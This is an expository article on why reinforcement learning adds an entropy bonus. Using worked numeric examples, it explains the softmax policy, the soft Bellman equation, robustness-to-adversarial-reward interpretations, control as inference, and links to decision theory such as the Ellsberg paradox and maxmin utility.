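# Robustness and control-as-inference justifications for entropy regularization

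## The entropy term and the question of what it is for

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying things and collecting rewards. Entropy regularization adds to the reward a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices, so the agent keeps taking actions that it rates as second best. The method is also called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt RL. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces it to a 1991 paper in which Williams and Peng used it as a practical trick to keep learning from settling on one action too early. Today soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for continuous control tasks such as moving a robot arm, maximizes reward plus entropy, and the usual recipe for training language models on human feedback includes a closely related term.

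Entropy regularization works well in practice, but it is less clear why, because randomness in the final policy earns no extra reward in the problems reinforcement learning usually studies.

### Why a known problem has a deterministic solution

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and dynamics, which are the probabilities of moving to each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that rewards and dynamics depend only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if, in every state, one action has probability one. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, often discounted so that later rewards count for less.

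Rawat's running example is a manager who decides each period whether to keep or replace a bus engine, which has either low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine then moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 and returns it to low mileage. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to keep a low-mileage engine and replace a high-mileage one, for an expected return of 5.345 starting from low mileage and 4.310 starting from high mileage.

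Suppose the manager tosses a coin to decide whether to replace a high-mileage engine. Replacing it is worth 4.310, and keeping it one more period and then acting well is worth 4.079, so the coin toss is worth their average, 4.195. An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so moving probability onto the better action never lowers the value. Doing this in every state produces a deterministic policy at least as good as the random one.

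The argument assumes that the rewards and dynamics stay fixed and that the agent sees the whole state. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) recalls an older result that when an agent cannot tell some states apart, a stochastic policy without memory can beat every deterministic one. Stochastic policies have no such advantage when the agent sees the whole state.

### Adding the entropy term

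Policy entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are in a state:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A deterministic policy has entropy zero. A policy that gives n actions equal probability has the largest possible entropy, log n, which for a fair coin is 0.693 nats. The entropy-regularized agent maximizes the expected sum, over all steps, of

reward + τ × H(π)

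where τ, the temperature, sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth. At any positive temperature, in the words of *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), "the agent is rewarded for randomizing".

The smallest interesting case, from *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019), has one state, one step and two actions, with rewards 2 and 1. At temperature τ = 1, the objective is expected reward plus entropy. The best policy is the softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/τ). Since exp(2) is 7.389 and exp(1) is 2.718, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. The expected reward is 1.731 and the entropy is 0.582, so the objective is 2.313. Always taking the better action scores 2 + 0 = 2, and choosing each action with equal probability scores 1.5 + 0.693 = 2.193.

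One can check that no other policy does better. For any policy π, the objective equals

τ log Σ exp(r(a)/τ) − τ × KL(π ‖ softmax)

The KL divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)) for a comparison policy ρ, measures how far π departs from ρ. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The first term does not depend on π, so the agent does best by playing the softmax policy, which makes the divergence zero. A 90/10 split, for instance, has a divergence of 0.088 from the softmax policy, so it scores 2.225 instead of 2.313.

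Even a tiny temperature rules out a deterministic policy, because entropy rises infinitely steeply from zero. Moving the first hundredth of probability to the worse action lowers expected reward by 0.01 and raises entropy by 0.056 nats. At a lower temperature the agent moves less probability, but it always moves some.

| Temperature | Probability of the better action | Expected reward | Entropy | Objective |
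|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 2.000 | 0.0005 | 2.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.881 | 0.365 | 2.063 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 0.582 | 2.313 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 1.622 | 0.663 | 2.948 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 1.525 | 0.692 | 8.444 |

As the temperature goes to zero, the policy approaches the deterministic one and the expected reward approaches 2. As the temperature goes to infinity, the policy approaches choosing both actions with equal probability and the expected reward falls to 1.5. The objective grows without limit, so its size doesn't measure how well the agent is doing. Pitis proves that the pattern in the middle columns holds generally, because in any finite discounted problem, actual return never increases as the temperature rises. The temperature is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling the rewards to 4 and 2 has the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature.

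### Entropy over many steps

When there is a future to consider, the agent needs to know what each next state is worth. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In ordinary reinforcement learning the value of a state is the largest Q available there. The soft Bellman equation replaces that maximum with a smoother function:

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

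Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

Here γ is the discount factor and V is the soft value, which counts future entropy bonuses along with future rewards. With n actions, V lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus τ log n. In the two-action example, V is 2.313, between 2 and 2.693.

Entropy regularization adds noise to each choice, and it can also make the agent give up reward to reach a state where it can randomize. Suppose the agent first picks one of two doors, with no discounting. Behind the left door is the earlier choice between rewards of 2 and 1. Behind the right door is a single action with a reward of 2.2. An ordinary agent goes right. For the regularized agent at temperature 1, the left door is worth 2.313, so it goes left with probability 0.528.

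A similar effect remains even as the temperature approaches zero. Suppose the rewards are changed so that both actions behind the left door give 2, while behind the right door one gives 2 and the other gives 0. Both doors now lead to a return of 2. But the left door's soft value exceeds the right door's by about τ log 2, and the softmax formula divides that difference by τ, so the agent goes left two times in three however small the temperature is. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for finite problems. Among all the policies that maximize return, the limit is the one with the least regularization penalty, which here means the most entropy over the whole episode, so its randomness doesn't reduce the return.

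Many authors write the regularizer as a penalty instead of a bonus. They subtract τ times the KL divergence of the agent's policy from a reference policy. If the reference is uniform over n actions, the divergence equals log n minus the entropy, so the two objectives differ by the constant τ log n at each step and have the same best policy. In the example, the penalty is 0.111 and the objective is 1.620, which is the bonus form's 2.313 minus 0.693. The same behaviour can therefore be described as the result of a reward for randomness or of a penalty for favouring some actions over others.

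This equivalence holds only if every state offers the same number of actions and the agent cannot change how long the episode lasts. Otherwise the constants do not cancel. For example, with the single-action right door and its reward of 2.2, the penalty version values the left door at 1.620, and the agent mostly goes right. When the reference is not uniform, as in language model training, the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(Q/τ). The penalty then keeps the policy near the reference, which may itself be far from random.

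### What does the agent get for its 0.269?

With the rewards fixed at 2 and 1, an agent that always took the first action would collect 2. The softmax agent collects 1.731 on average, about 13 percent less, and further learning cannot close the gap while the temperature stays at 1. Eysenbach and Levine find the method's success surprising because it optimizes a different objective from the one people use to judge it.

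Pitis states the conflict in terms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In that theory, a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes, so a 0.731 chance of 2 and a 0.269 chance of 1 are together worth 1.731. The regularized agent values its position at 2.313, and nothing in the theory justifies the extra 0.582.

Economists' models of discrete choice remove the loss by giving each action an extra payoff that the chooser sees and the observer does not. Suppose the two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, and each gets an independent random extra from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1 and mean zero. A chooser who always takes the higher total will pick the first action 73.1 percent of the time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the entropy term equals the expected hidden payoff from choosing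 this way, here 0.582. The chooser therefore gives up nothing and does not randomize. This is a good account of why a person might look like a softmax agent, but it does not explain why a program that knows the rewards and has no hidden payoffs should choose at random.

Reinforcement learning researchers most often justify the entropy term as an aid to exploration. An agent has to try actions to learn their rewards, and the entropy bonus keeps it trying different ones. Eysenbach and Levine object that ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce random policies without an entropy term. They add that many papers train a random policy but evaluate its deterministic counterpart, which suggests that the random policy was not the goal. Rawat adds that the exploration is undirected, because the bonus spreads probability over all actions whether or not the agent is uncertain about them.

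The other common answer is that entropy makes optimization easier. Most learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps, and entropy makes the objective they climb smoother. This answer has solid mathematical support. *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) works with a regularized value that is smooth in the policy's parameters, and *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends a guarantee of fast convergence to problems too large for a table of states and actions. Eysenbach and Levine object that none of this explains why the solution to a smoother but different problem should be a good solution to the original one.

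A standard bound, given by Pitis, partly answers that complaint. The regularized policy loses at most τ log n/(1 − γ) in return, which goes to zero with the temperature. For the bus engine at temperature 0.01, the bound is 0.07, small compared with a return of about 5. At temperature 1 it is 6.9, more than the optimal return. The bound therefore answers the complaint only if the agent keeps the temperature low or lowers it during training. Both common answers have this limit, because they give reasons to randomize while learning, and the agent in the two-action example has nothing left to learn.

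### Means and ends

Two further arguments try to explain why the finished policy itself should be random.

In the robustness argument, an adversary may alter the rewards or the dynamics, within limits, after seeing the agent's policy. Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2019 that reward plus entropy equals the worst-case return over a certain set of altered rewards. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), they extended the approach to altered dynamics, where a modified objective gives a lower bound on the worst case.

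*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out the inference argument in full. The argument assumes that the probability of success grows exponentially with reward, then computes the probability that the agent took each action, given that it succeeded. In the two-action example, these probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. The objective that this calculation optimizes includes the entropy term without anyone having added it as a bonus.

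Both arguments suggest that the agent's randomness is a means to an end. If the entropy term follows from a concern with worst-case return, or from the rules of probability, it would be a mistake to interpret that randomness as a preference for variety.

Philosophers call this the contrast between instrumental value, which a thing has for someone who wants it because of what it leads to, and final value, which it has for someone who wants it for its own sake. Most people want a vaccination only instrumentally, while many want the company of their friends for its own sake. The same thing can have both kinds of value, as exercise does for people who enjoy it. A rough test is whether someone would still want the thing if it no longer led to anything else. An agent that randomized only to protect itself against an adversary would, on learning that there was none, take the first action every time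 and get a reward of 2, whereas an agent with a taste for variety would keep randomizing and give up the 0.269. The same distinction applies when someone asks whether a future of endless repetition would be worse because of its sameness or only because of its risks.

One cannot tell from the objective alone which agent one is looking at. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) lists several distinct motivations for the entropy-regularized objective, all of which lead to the same solution. Pitis, who derives the entropy term from consistency conditions on choice, does not treat it as merely a means, and interprets the extra 0.582 as the value to the agent of choosing for itself instead of having the outcome imposed on it.

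## Policy entropy as protection against worst-case rewards

The softmax agent in the two-action example gets an average reward of 1.731 when it could get 2. In the robustness argument, the agent gives up the other 0.269 for protection in case its information about the rewards is wrong. A policy that puts all its probability on one action does badly if that action's reward is lower than expected.

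Up to a constant, the entropy term equals the most that an imagined adversary could take from the agent by altering the rewards within a certain limit. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest derivation, using the penalty form, in which the agent loses τ times the KL divergence of its policy π from a reference policy ρ.

### From a penalty to an adversary

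The derivation relies on the convex conjugate, a way of describing a convex (upward-curving) function by the straight lines that touch it from below. Take the function y²/2. For any number x, the line xy − x²/2 touches the curve at y = x and lies below it everywhere else. The height of the curve at any y is therefore the height of the highest line there:

y²/2 = max over x of [xy − x²/2]

At y = 3, the line with x = 3 gives 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, the correct height, while the line with x = 2 gives only 4. The subtracted term, x²/2, is the conjugate.

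The KL penalty is a convex function of the action probabilities, so the same method applies, with one number Δ(a) for each action in place of x. Its conjugate is the logarithm of an average of exponentials:

τ KL(π ‖ ρ) = max over Δ of [Σ π(a)Δ(a) − τ log Σ ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ)]

Subtracting the penalty from the expected reward turns the maximum into a minimum:

Σ π(a)r(a) − τ KL(π ‖ ρ) = min over Δ of [Σ π(a)(r(a) − Δ(a)) + τ log Σ ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ)]

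Δ(a) now reduces the reward for action a, or raises it if Δ(a) is negative. We can picture an adversary who chooses Δ to make the total as small as possible, while the logarithmic term penalizes large reductions.

A fixed limit can replace the price. If the adversary adds 0.1 to every cut, the agent's expected reward falls by 0.1 and the price rises by 0.1, so the total stays the same. The adversary can therefore adjust its cuts until the price is zero without losing anything. That leaves a game with no price, in which the cuts in each state must satisfy

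Σ ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

The cuts Δ are limited so that the average of exp(Δ/temperature), weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, is at most 1. The uncertainty set consists of all altered rewards r − Δ that meet this limit.

A direct check confirms the result. For any cuts within the limit,

Σ π(a)Δ(a) − τ KL(π ‖ ρ) = τ Σ π(a) log[ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ)/π(a)] ≤ τ log Σ ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 0

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. So the adversary can never take more from the agent than the KL penalty. It takes exactly that much by choosing

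Δ(a) = τ log(π(a)/ρ(a))

because the fraction inside the logarithm is then 1 for every action. This worst choice cuts the rewards of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the rewards of actions that it takes less often. Maximizing expected reward minus the KL penalty is therefore the same problem as maximizing the worst-case expected reward over the uncertainty set.

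### What the premium buys

In the two-action example at temperature 1, with a uniform reference, the worst-case adversary against the softmax agent lowers the reward for action 1 by log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380. It raises the reward for action 2 by 0.620, because log(0.269/0.5) = −0.620. Both rewards become 1.620 (2 − 0.380 and 1 + 0.620), and the adversary cannot push the softmax agent's expected reward below that.

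Other policies do worse against their own worst cases:

| Policy | Expected reward, unaltered | Rewards after the worst change | Worst-case expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 2 | 1.307, and as high as the adversary likes | 1.307 |
| 90/10 | 1.9 | 1.412 and 2.609 | 1.532 |
| Softmax (73/27) | 1.731 | 1.620 and 1.620 | 1.620 |
| 50/50 | 1.5 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |

If an agent always takes action 1, the adversary can raise the reward for action 2 as much as it likes, because the agent never collects it. Doing so leaves almost the whole limit available for lowering the reward for action 1, and the reduction approaches log 2, or 0.693. The agent's guaranteed reward is then only 2 − log 2 = 1.307. The softmax agent gives up 0.269 of expected reward to gain 0.313 in the worst case.

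The temperature sets how far the adversary can go. With a uniform reference over two actions, no cut can exceed τ log 2.

| Temperature | Largest possible cut | Guarantee, always action 1 | Guarantee, softmax policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 1.931 | 1.931 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 1.653 | 1.717 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 1.307 | 1.620 |
| 2 | 1.386 | 0.614 | 1.562 |
| 10 | 6.931 | −4.931 | 1.512 |

At temperature 0.1, the protection is of little use because the possible reward cuts are small compared with the gap of 1 between the rewards. At temperature 10, it is very useful if one believes that the rewards of 2 and 1 could be wrong by almost 7.

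When the reference policy ρ is not uniform, the most the adversary can cut from the reward for action a is −τ log ρ(a), which is smaller for actions that the reference takes more often. With τ = 1 and a reference that takes action 1 nine times in ten and action 2 otherwise, the largest cuts are 0.105 for action 1 and 2.303 for action 2. A KL penalty therefore suits someone who trusts the reward estimates for familiar behaviour and distrusts them elsewhere. Brekelmans and colleagues think the adversarial interpretation is especially relevant when the rewards have to be estimated from data, as in learning from human preferences.

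### The indifference condition

After the worst change, both actions give the softmax agent a reward of 1.620, so it has no reason to prefer either. The same indifference appears in a Nash equilibrium. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so a player who randomizes must be indifferent between the actions in the mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, every choice does equally well against an opponent who picks uniformly at random, but a player who always chose rock would lose to an opponent who always chose paper.

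Here too, if the rewards were fixed at 1.620 for both actions, an agent that always took action 1 would also get 1.620. The softmax probabilities matter because any others would let the adversary push the guarantee below 1.620. If the agent shifts to a 90/10 split, for example, the adversary cuts the reward for action 1 to 1.412 and the guarantee falls to 1.532. In this game, the agent mixes actions only because of what the adversary would otherwise do.

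Over many steps, the value Q(s,a) takes the place of the immediate reward, and the condition becomes

Q(s,a) − τ log(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)) = V(s)

for every action in every state. The worst cut is therefore Q − V, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage: how much better an action is than the value of the state.

In the earlier example, the agent first picks one of two doors, with a choice between rewards of 2 and 1 behind the left door and a single reward of 2.2 behind the right. In the penalty form at temperature 1, the agent goes right with probability 0.64. The adversary cuts the reward for going right by 0.25, adds 0.33 for going left, and sets both rewards behind the left door to 1.62. Every route then returns 1.95.

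Brekelmans and colleagues computed these worst-case reward changes for a small grid world, in which the agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the goal, the adversary cuts the reward for moving to the goal and raises the rewards for moving toward the water. They also tested whether training had succeeded by checking whether the altered values were equal across all actions in each state. Any policy that gives every action some probability has a worst case, but only the optimal policy meets this condition.

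Planning for the worst case can still produce a deterministic policy. The KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the α-divergences, and each member sets a different limit on the adversary. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with α = 2, temperature 0.1, a uniform reference and rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. The worst change moves the rewards to 1.05 and 0.95, but the agent still prefers action 1 and takes it every time.

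The two cases differ in what the adversary gains by raising the reward of an action that the agent never takes. Under the KL limit, a larger raise to action 2 always allows a slightly larger cut to action 1, and these raises eventually make action 2 worth taking occasionally. In the α = 2 case, the cut to action 1 reaches its maximum of 0.05 once the adversary has raised action 2 by 0.15. So whether caution about reward errors leads to a random policy depends on the shape of the uncertainty set, and someone who justifies entropy by robustness needs a reason to expect errors that follow the KL limit.

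### What the guarantee promises

For every altered reward in the uncertainty set, the policy's expected return is at least the value of the penalized objective. Brekelmans and colleagues describe this as a form of zero-shot generalization, meaning acceptable performance under new rewards without further learning. Suppose the true rewards are 1.5 for action 1 and 2.05 for action 2, which lie just inside the set. The softmax agent's expected return is then 1.648, above its guaranteed minimum of 1.620. An agent that always took action 1 would get 1.5.

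The guarantee is only a lower bound, so another policy may earn more under the true rewards. With rewards of 1.5 and 2.05, for example, always taking action 2 would earn more. The bound applies to the average over the agent's random choices and chance in the environment, so a single episode can fall below it.

A more serious restriction is that the adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others. Because the exponential function is convex, the limit implies that the average cut, weighted by the reference policy, is never positive. The set therefore excludes the simplest mistake, in which one reward is overestimated and the others are right. Suppose the true reward is 1.8 for action 1, lower than believed, and 1 for action 2, as believed. The softmax agent's expected reward is then 1.585, which is below the floor guaranteed within the set, while an agent that always took action 1 would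 get 1.8. The set also excludes any equal reduction in all rewards, however small.

A worked example by Eysenbach and Levine has the same feature. An agent chooses an action and receives a penalty that grows with the square of the action's distance from a target. The adversary moves the target, but it also halves the weight of the penalty. An engineer who expects the target to move while the penalty keeps its full weight would have to check separately whether that change fits within the limit.

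The theorem still holds. People usually choose the temperature because learning goes well with it, but the choice amounts to an assumption about how large the errors in the reward are and how they offset one another. If that assumption is badly off, the agent either gives up reward for protection it does not need or lacks protection it does need.

### From forecasting to control

The idea began in the theory of prediction. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability q(x) to each outcome x and incurs a loss of −log q(x), called log-loss, when x occurs. With two possible outcomes, a 50/50 forecast has a loss of 0.693 whatever happens. A 90/10 forecast has a loss of 0.105 if the favoured outcome occurs and 2.303 if it does not. If an opponent controls the outcome, the safest forecast is 50/50, which is also the distribution with the most entropy. Flemming Topsøe described this game in 1979. Peter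 Grünwald and Philip Dawid extended it to other kinds of loss, each with its own version of entropy, in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004).

In control, the roles are reversed, so the agent chooses the outcome, its action a, and the adversary forecasts it. The agent receives −log q(a), which is large when the adversary gave that action a low probability. The adversary's best forecast is the agent's actual policy, and the average amount the agent receives is then the policy's entropy. Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis on maximum causal entropy helped extend the idea to sequential decisions, where each action may depend on the current state.

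Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee added rewards to the game in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014). In the theory they were interpreting, the KL penalty represents the resources used to process information. They showed that, for a single decision, one can also explain the penalty by an adversary who is penalized for changing the rewards, and they pointed out the indifference condition. Brekelmans and colleagues note that Ortega and Lee did not describe the set of rewards against which the agent is safe.

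Eysenbach and Levine gave such a set in 2019 for problems with many steps. At temperature 1, it contains every reward function of the form

r(s,a) − log q(a|s)

where q is any policy. Their theorem equates expected return plus entropy with the worst-case return over this set. The proof takes only a few lines, because the log-loss result turns the entropy into a minimum over forecasts q, and the forecast then joins the reward. Their 2021 paper repeated the result with a different set, as a step toward a theorem about altered dynamics.

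Two other papers from 2021 widened the result. *Regularized Policies Are Reward Robust*, by Hisham Husain, Kamil Ciosek and Ryota Tomioka, covered any convex regularizer, including penalties on which states the agent visits. In their version, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem once the adversary has fixed the rewards. *Twice Regularized MDPs*, by Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor, worked in the opposite direction, deriving the regularizer from the uncertainty set that a designer wants. This order is more natural for someone whose main concern is robustness.

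Ortega and Lee computed the worst-case reward changes from the agent's policy, while Husain and colleagues computed them from the values of states. Brekelmans and colleagues then proved that the two calculations agree at the optimum. They also used the reference policy to answer a question that Eysenbach and Levine had left open.

### An adversary who only raises rewards

The puzzle arises when one applies the argument to plain entropy, with no reference policy. The limit on the adversary becomes

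Σ exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

which is a sum where the earlier limit had an average. Every term in the sum is positive, so each must be below 1 when there are at least two actions, and every cut must be negative. In other words, the adversary can only raise rewards. In the two-action example, its worst choice raises action 1 by 0.313 and action 2 by 1.313, so both pay 2.313. The original rewards lie outside the set, because two cuts of zero give a sum of 2.

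This is an odd sort of protection, as Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge. In the appendix to their 2019 paper, they call the rewards in the set "easier" than the original, and in 2021 they state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward function used in training. They also found that a higher temperature shrinks the set, which, taken at face value, means that more entropy makes the agent less robust. For example, an adversary who raises both rewards equally must raise them by at least 0.693 at temperature 1 and 1.386 at temperature 2.

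Brekelmans and colleagues trace both oddities to a missing constant. The agent receives the adversary's forecasting loss, −log q(a), which is always positive, so the agent gains from every round of the game. The KL form subtracts τ log n from the agent's reward for each choice among n actions, which equals the adversary's loss under a uniform forecast. At temperature 1 this constant is 0.693, and subtracting it lowers both altered rewards from 2.313 to 1.620. The original rewards then lie inside the set, the adversary can reduce some rewards, and the set grows with the temperature.

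In the two-action problem, subtracting log 2 from every reward in the set leaves the best policy unchanged. Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2019 that this holds for any constant added to every reward in the set. Log 2 is the smallest amount that brings the original rewards into the set, but infinitely many other amounts would also do so. Subtracting 1, for example, would give a larger set, a guarantee of 1.313 and the same policy. One therefore cannot tell from an agent's behaviour which adversary it is guarding against, or whether that adversary can lower any reward. It is sensible to prefer the repaired set so that the agent's own best estimate is among the possibilities it guards against, but the mathematics does not require this choice.

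The repair changes the policy when states offer different numbers of actions. In the two-door example, the agent slightly favours the left door under plain entropy but mostly goes right with the repair. Preferring the left door makes sense as a response to an adversary only if the adversary must raise rewards wherever the agent has a choice. So protection against worse rewards cannot justify preferring states merely because they offer more actions.

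Protection against worst-case rewards can justify a preference for states with several good actions. Consider the variant where the actions behind the left door give rewards of 2 and 2, and those behind the right door give 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the left door guarantees 2, because an agent that chooses between its two actions with equal probability loses nothing to an adversary who must offset each cut with a raise. The right door guarantees only 1.434. The agent therefore has reason to prefer the left door even if it doesn't value variety for its own sake.

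### Fixed sets and sets that move with the policy

In an ordinary worst-case problem, every policy faces the same set of possible rewards. Some theorems in this literature let this uncertainty set depend on the policy, which weakens what they establish, because any objective can be written as a worst case if the set can change freely with the policy. Suppose a designer wants to penalize an agent 5 points whenever its policy is not perfectly uniform. The penalty can be described as an adversary who must leave the rewards alone when the policy is uniform and must subtract 5 otherwise, but this description is no reason to consider the uniform policy prudent.

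The 2019 theorem of Eysenbach and Levine uses a fixed set of rewards, since q ranges over all policies whatever the agent does. The KL result of Brekelmans and colleagues also uses a fixed set. Their notation indexes the set by the policy, but the limit in each state depends only on the reference policy and the temperature. Both results therefore support the claim that the regularized policy performs best in the worst case.

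In Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 theorem, the set of rewards available to the adversary depends on the policy. The limit ε applies to the adversary's changes over a whole episode, averaged over the states that the policy visits. The adversary can therefore make large changes in states that the policy rarely enters, so the set can differ between two policies. This dependence is weaker than in the example of the fine, and it disappears when there is only one state. Eysenbach and Levine also point out a smaller, fixed set within the policy-dependent one, which limits the changes in each state separately.

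Their theorem as stated equates the worst case with return plus entropy for some positive budget, but the two are equal only when the budget is zero. With a positive budget ε, the adversary can lower the return by a further ε. This reduction is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change. In the two-action example, a budget of log 2 gives the KL set of Brekelmans and colleagues, with its guarantee of 1.620.

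The sets that Derman and colleagues associate with the KL penalty also depend on the policy. Brekelmans and colleagues report that in these sets the adversary may cut each reward separately, by at most τ log(π(a)/ρ(a)). For the softmax agent, each altered reward must be at least 1.620, while for the 90/10 policy the minimums are 1.412 and 2.609. These sets are smaller than the fixed KL set but give each policy the same worst case.

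Even with a fixed set of possible rewards, an equivalence between entropy regularization and robustness can be uninformative. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any such set, there is a reward function for which the entropy-regularized policy is also the policy that does best in the worst case over the set. But the proof uses the log probabilities of that worst-case policy as the reward, so the theorem helps only after one has solved the robust problem.

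They also give a more useful method, in which a designer with a list of candidate rewards looks for a pessimistic reward function whose fixed set contains all of them. Suppose the rewards for the two actions might be 2 and 1, or 1 and 2. With plain entropy at temperature 1, the best pessimistic reward is 0.687 for each action. The regularized agent then chooses each action with probability 1/2 and is guaranteed an expected reward of at least 1.380. Its expected reward is 1.5 under both candidates, which is the best possible worst case. The guarantee is lower because it also covers rewards in the set that the designer did not list.

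## When uncertainty about reward calls for a random policy

An agent can account for uncertainty about its rewards and still take the same action every time, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to randomize. The softmax policy is optimal in the adversarial game because the agent cares only about the worst case, the adversary cannot see which action the agent draws, and the adversary can lower one action's reward only by raising another's. If any of these conditions fails, the best policy is often deterministic.

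### Worst cases and averages

Suppose the rewards for actions 1 and 2 are either 2 and 1 or 1 and 2, and the agent assigns the first case a probability of 0.6. The expected reward is then 1.6 for action 1 and 1.4 for action 2. An agent that maximizes expected reward always takes action 1, because taking action 2 would lower its expected reward by 0.2.

The same holds over many steps. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the return as a sum over states and actions, with each reward weighted by how often the policy collects it. Averaging the return over several possible reward functions therefore gives the same result as computing the return with the average reward function, and a problem with known rewards has a deterministic solution. An agent that maximizes this average and learns nothing new while it acts gains nothing by randomizing, however uncertain it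 is about the rewards.

In the worst case, always taking action 1 yields 1, while choosing by a fair coin toss yields 1.5 on average. In Grand-Clément's own example, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. A policy that takes action 1 with probability x guarantees an expected reward of the smaller of x and 1 − x at each step, so the best x is 1/2.

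The worst-case calculation does not use the probability of 0.6. If the agent were 99 percent sure that the rewards were 2 and 1, it would still toss the coin, giving up 0.49 of expected reward to protect against a 1 percent chance. That makes sense for an agent without trustworthy probabilities, but is hard to defend for one that has them. The KL limit is less crude, since the adversary can cut one reward by a large amount only by raising another by more. But the limit only determines which rewards the adversary can choose, and the agent still ignores how likely those rewards are.

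### When the adversary chooses

So far the adversary has seen the agent's policy but not the action drawn from it. Suppose it also sees the action before it alters the rewards. Under the KL limit at temperature 1, it can then cut that action's reward by almost log 2, as it could against an agent that always took action 1. Action 1 still guarantees 1.307, and action 2 guarantees 0.307. The softmax agent averages 1.038 over its draws, so it would do better to take action 1 every time.

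The agent also does not need to randomize if the adversary has to announce the altered rewards before the agent picks a policy, because both actions then have a reward of 1.620 and either is optimal.

| When the adversary chooses the rewards | Best guarantee | Does the agent need to randomize? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent picks a policy, and the agent sees them | 1.620 | No |
| After seeing the policy, but before the agent draws an action | 1.620 | Yes |
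| After seeing the action | 1.307 | No |

The top two guarantees are equal because of a minimax theorem. Grand-Clément proves that for any closed, bounded and convex set of rewards, the guarantee is the same whether the agent or the adversary commits first. Letting the adversary see the draw lowers the guarantee.

Decision theorists have argued about the same point since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 100 balls, some red and some black, in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on an urn known to hold 50 of each. Howard Raiffa replied that they could toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on. If the unknown urn holds k red balls, the chance of winning is then half of k/100 plus half of (100 − k)/100, which is 1/2 for every k. The coin makes the unknown urn as good a bet as the known one, and the softmax agent hedges in the same way, by randomizing.

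*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, 1989) builds this hedge into a theory of choice. The agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions, and one axiom states that mixing two equally good options never makes the agent worse off. In this framework the coin is flipped after the ball's colour is settled, so the two bets offset each other whatever the colour. *Uncertainty Aversion and Preference for Randomisation* (Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey, 1996) shows that the preference for mixing can disappear in Leonard Savage's framework, which treats the coin as one more unknown part of the world. There the agent may suspect that red balls are scarce when the coin picks red and that black balls are scarce when it picks black, as if an adversary moved after seeing the action. In experiments by Dominiak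 and Schnedler (2011) and by Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2019), few people strictly preferred to randomize.

An agent might also be unsure whether the adversary can see its draw. Suppose it gives weight w to the guarantee against an adversary who cannot, and 1 − w to the guarantee against one who can. With a uniform reference over two actions at temperature 1, the weighted guarantee is

expected reward − log 2 + w × H(π)

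The doubt therefore acts like a lower temperature. With w = 1/2, the best policy in the two-action example takes action 1 with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73.

The timing favours Raiffa when the reward is misspecified, because a designer writes the reward function, or fits it to human ratings, before the agent acts, and its mistakes do not change when the agent randomizes. A live opponent may be able to respond after the random choice is made. For example, a night guard who picks a route at random gains something against a burglar who has studied the guard's habits, but nothing against one who is watching the guard walk.

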